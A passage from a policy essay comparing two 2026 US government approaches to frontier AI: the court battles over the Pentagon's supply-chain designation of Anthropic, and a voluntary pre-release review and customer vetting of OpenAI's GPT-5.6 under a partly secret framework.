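Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and on Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length.

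| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone may manipulate a product so that it stops working as needed, whatever their motive |
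| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Milder measures | The government's records mention none that it considered | The government could choose a clean break |

The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could avoid "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each of the Pentagon's main contractors. Category decisions are usually justified this way, on the grounds that reviewing each case takes too much work, but here the argument supported a ban. The argument is weaker if a simple rule could have separated the dangerous uses from the rest. For example, the Pentagon could have removed Claude from systems where a sudden refusal might lead to deaths and kept it for drafting reports.

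The courts also disagreed about drift. Michael had warned that Anthropic could alter Claude during a war. The California court said that a deployed model cannot change on its own, and that the military and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The appeals court said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

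Each court has a point. Testing protects the military from an obvious change in the next version, but it might miss a subtle one. That is true of any supplier's model, however. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI, and it based its case for treating Anthropic differently on trust.

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right, the limits in OpenAI's agreement will last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

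The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

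Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, it might not regain the lost work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers.

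The California court cited news reports from the spring that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. The court had temporarily blocked part of the ban by then, but the reports still suggest that officials could judge one use of an Anthropic model on its own when they wanted it enough.

### A voluntary review of new models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which replaced a stricter draft. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the order as setting up a voluntary framework for frontier models. Under the order, the government asks companies to give national security agencies up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, mainly because of what those models can do in cyberattacks. The threshold for a "covered frontier model" is classified.

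The order does not let the government approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. On paper, officials can review an individual model and warn the company about it, but the company still decides what to do.

That same month, OpenAI told staff that the government would approve access to its new model, GPT-5.6, customer by customer. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The White House told CNBC that it does not approve releases.

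These accounts may be compatible. Officials could have vetted customers for an early version without claiming any power over the general release. OpenAI could also have agreed to wait for the government's answer about each customer. For a security company waiting for access, that voluntary process would have had nearly the same effect as a legally required approval.

Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published how many customers officials considered, how they chose them or what the review found. The general release came 37 days after Trump signed the order, which was long enough for a full 30-day review but doesn't show that one took place. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials were satisfied with the model or ran out of time. A flaw that reviewers found and OpenAI then fixed would be good evidence for reviewing models before release. If reviewers found nothing, the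 value of the delay would depend on how thoroughly they had looked.

### The case for and against approving customers

Government vetting has some advantages over company vetting. Anthropic and OpenAI already vet customers for their Glasswing and Daybreak programmes, but they rely largely on public records and what applicants tell them. Intelligence agencies may know that an ordinary-looking security firm is a front for a foreign government. They could also notice when a customer refused by one AI company applies to another. If a model is very good at hacking, keeping it from even one such customer could prevent a lot of damage. A staged release also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool.

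The most obvious problem is delay. If 500 companies applied and officials could clear 20 each working day, the last would wait five weeks. Many of those companies would be defenders, who would have to use weaker tools while they waited. Officials could reduce the harm by starting with hospitals and power companies, but then they would need a way to rank everyone else.

Favouritism is harder to rule out. An official could put a political ally first or leave a critic until last, and without published criteria the critic would struggle to prove it. The worry is not just theoretical, because the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. But the appeals court saw no such motive, and no evidence of favouritism involving GPT-5.6 has emerged.

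Legal authority is also a problem. The order gives the government no power to refuse anyone, so a customer refused access to GPT-5.6 might have had no official decision to challenge, whereas people can challenge an agency's decision on a specific permit. An AI company can decline to take part in a voluntary process, but one that had just watched the government exclude Anthropic might not feel free to decline.

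### A category that outsiders cannot read

The customer-by-customer approvals that OpenAI described came before the government had finished its framework. An official said the government had met the order's 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September.

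By October, critics were describing the arrangement as more than voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. He says it remains unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A company would need to know whether such sharing is allowed before having a model tested abroad.

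The government has reasons to keep some of the framework secret. An enemy could learn from a detailed list of tests which attacks the government fears most. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the category consistently. Suppose two companies release similar models in the same month and officials review only one. The other model may have fallen below the threshold, or its company may have had better political connections or left out an unfavourable test result. Outsiders couldn't tell which, just as they can't tell whether a missing audit in New York is a violation or a lawful exemption.

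Category gaming would be just as hard to detect. A company that had seen the threshold could stay below it by splitting up its updates, and nobody else would know what the threshold was. Secrecy therefore protects best against companies that have not read the framework, but the companies it covers are the ones that most need to understand it. Officials could also move the threshold between reviews without anyone outside noticing.

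The government could publish part of the framework without revealing the tests. It could name the kinds of ability that lead to a review and report how many models it had examined, how long each review took and how many customers it had refused. Auditors with security clearance, perhaps from the Government Accountability Office, could then check a sample of decisions against the classified threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written about the same order, similarly calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

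### Two cases from one administration

In both cases officials wanted the final decision, though they seem to have taken opposite approaches to getting it. When the Pentagon was the customer, a broad category gave it that control, because nobody could question a use it considered lawful. When the government was overseeing a model, individual approval let it control who got access. An organisation's preference for one approach may therefore depend partly on whether it expects to ask for permission or give it.

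The government could also defend both positions on their merits. The military knows what it plans to do with a model and answers for the results, whereas an unknown customer with a powerful hacking tool may do neither. Two cases involving the same officials, a few months apart, are too few to show whether the government acted for these reasons or just wanted control.

These two cases are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually does. A dispute over two excluded uses can end with a government excluding the whole company, and a voluntary review can look like an approval to the company going through it. Neither case shows how much harm either approach prevented. Nobody has reported a use of Claude that Anthropic's exclusions stopped, or a dangerous customer whom officials kept from using GPT-5.6. Routine contracts and reviews would be more typical, but less is known about them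 because they seldom lead to lawsuits that make the negotiators' emails public.
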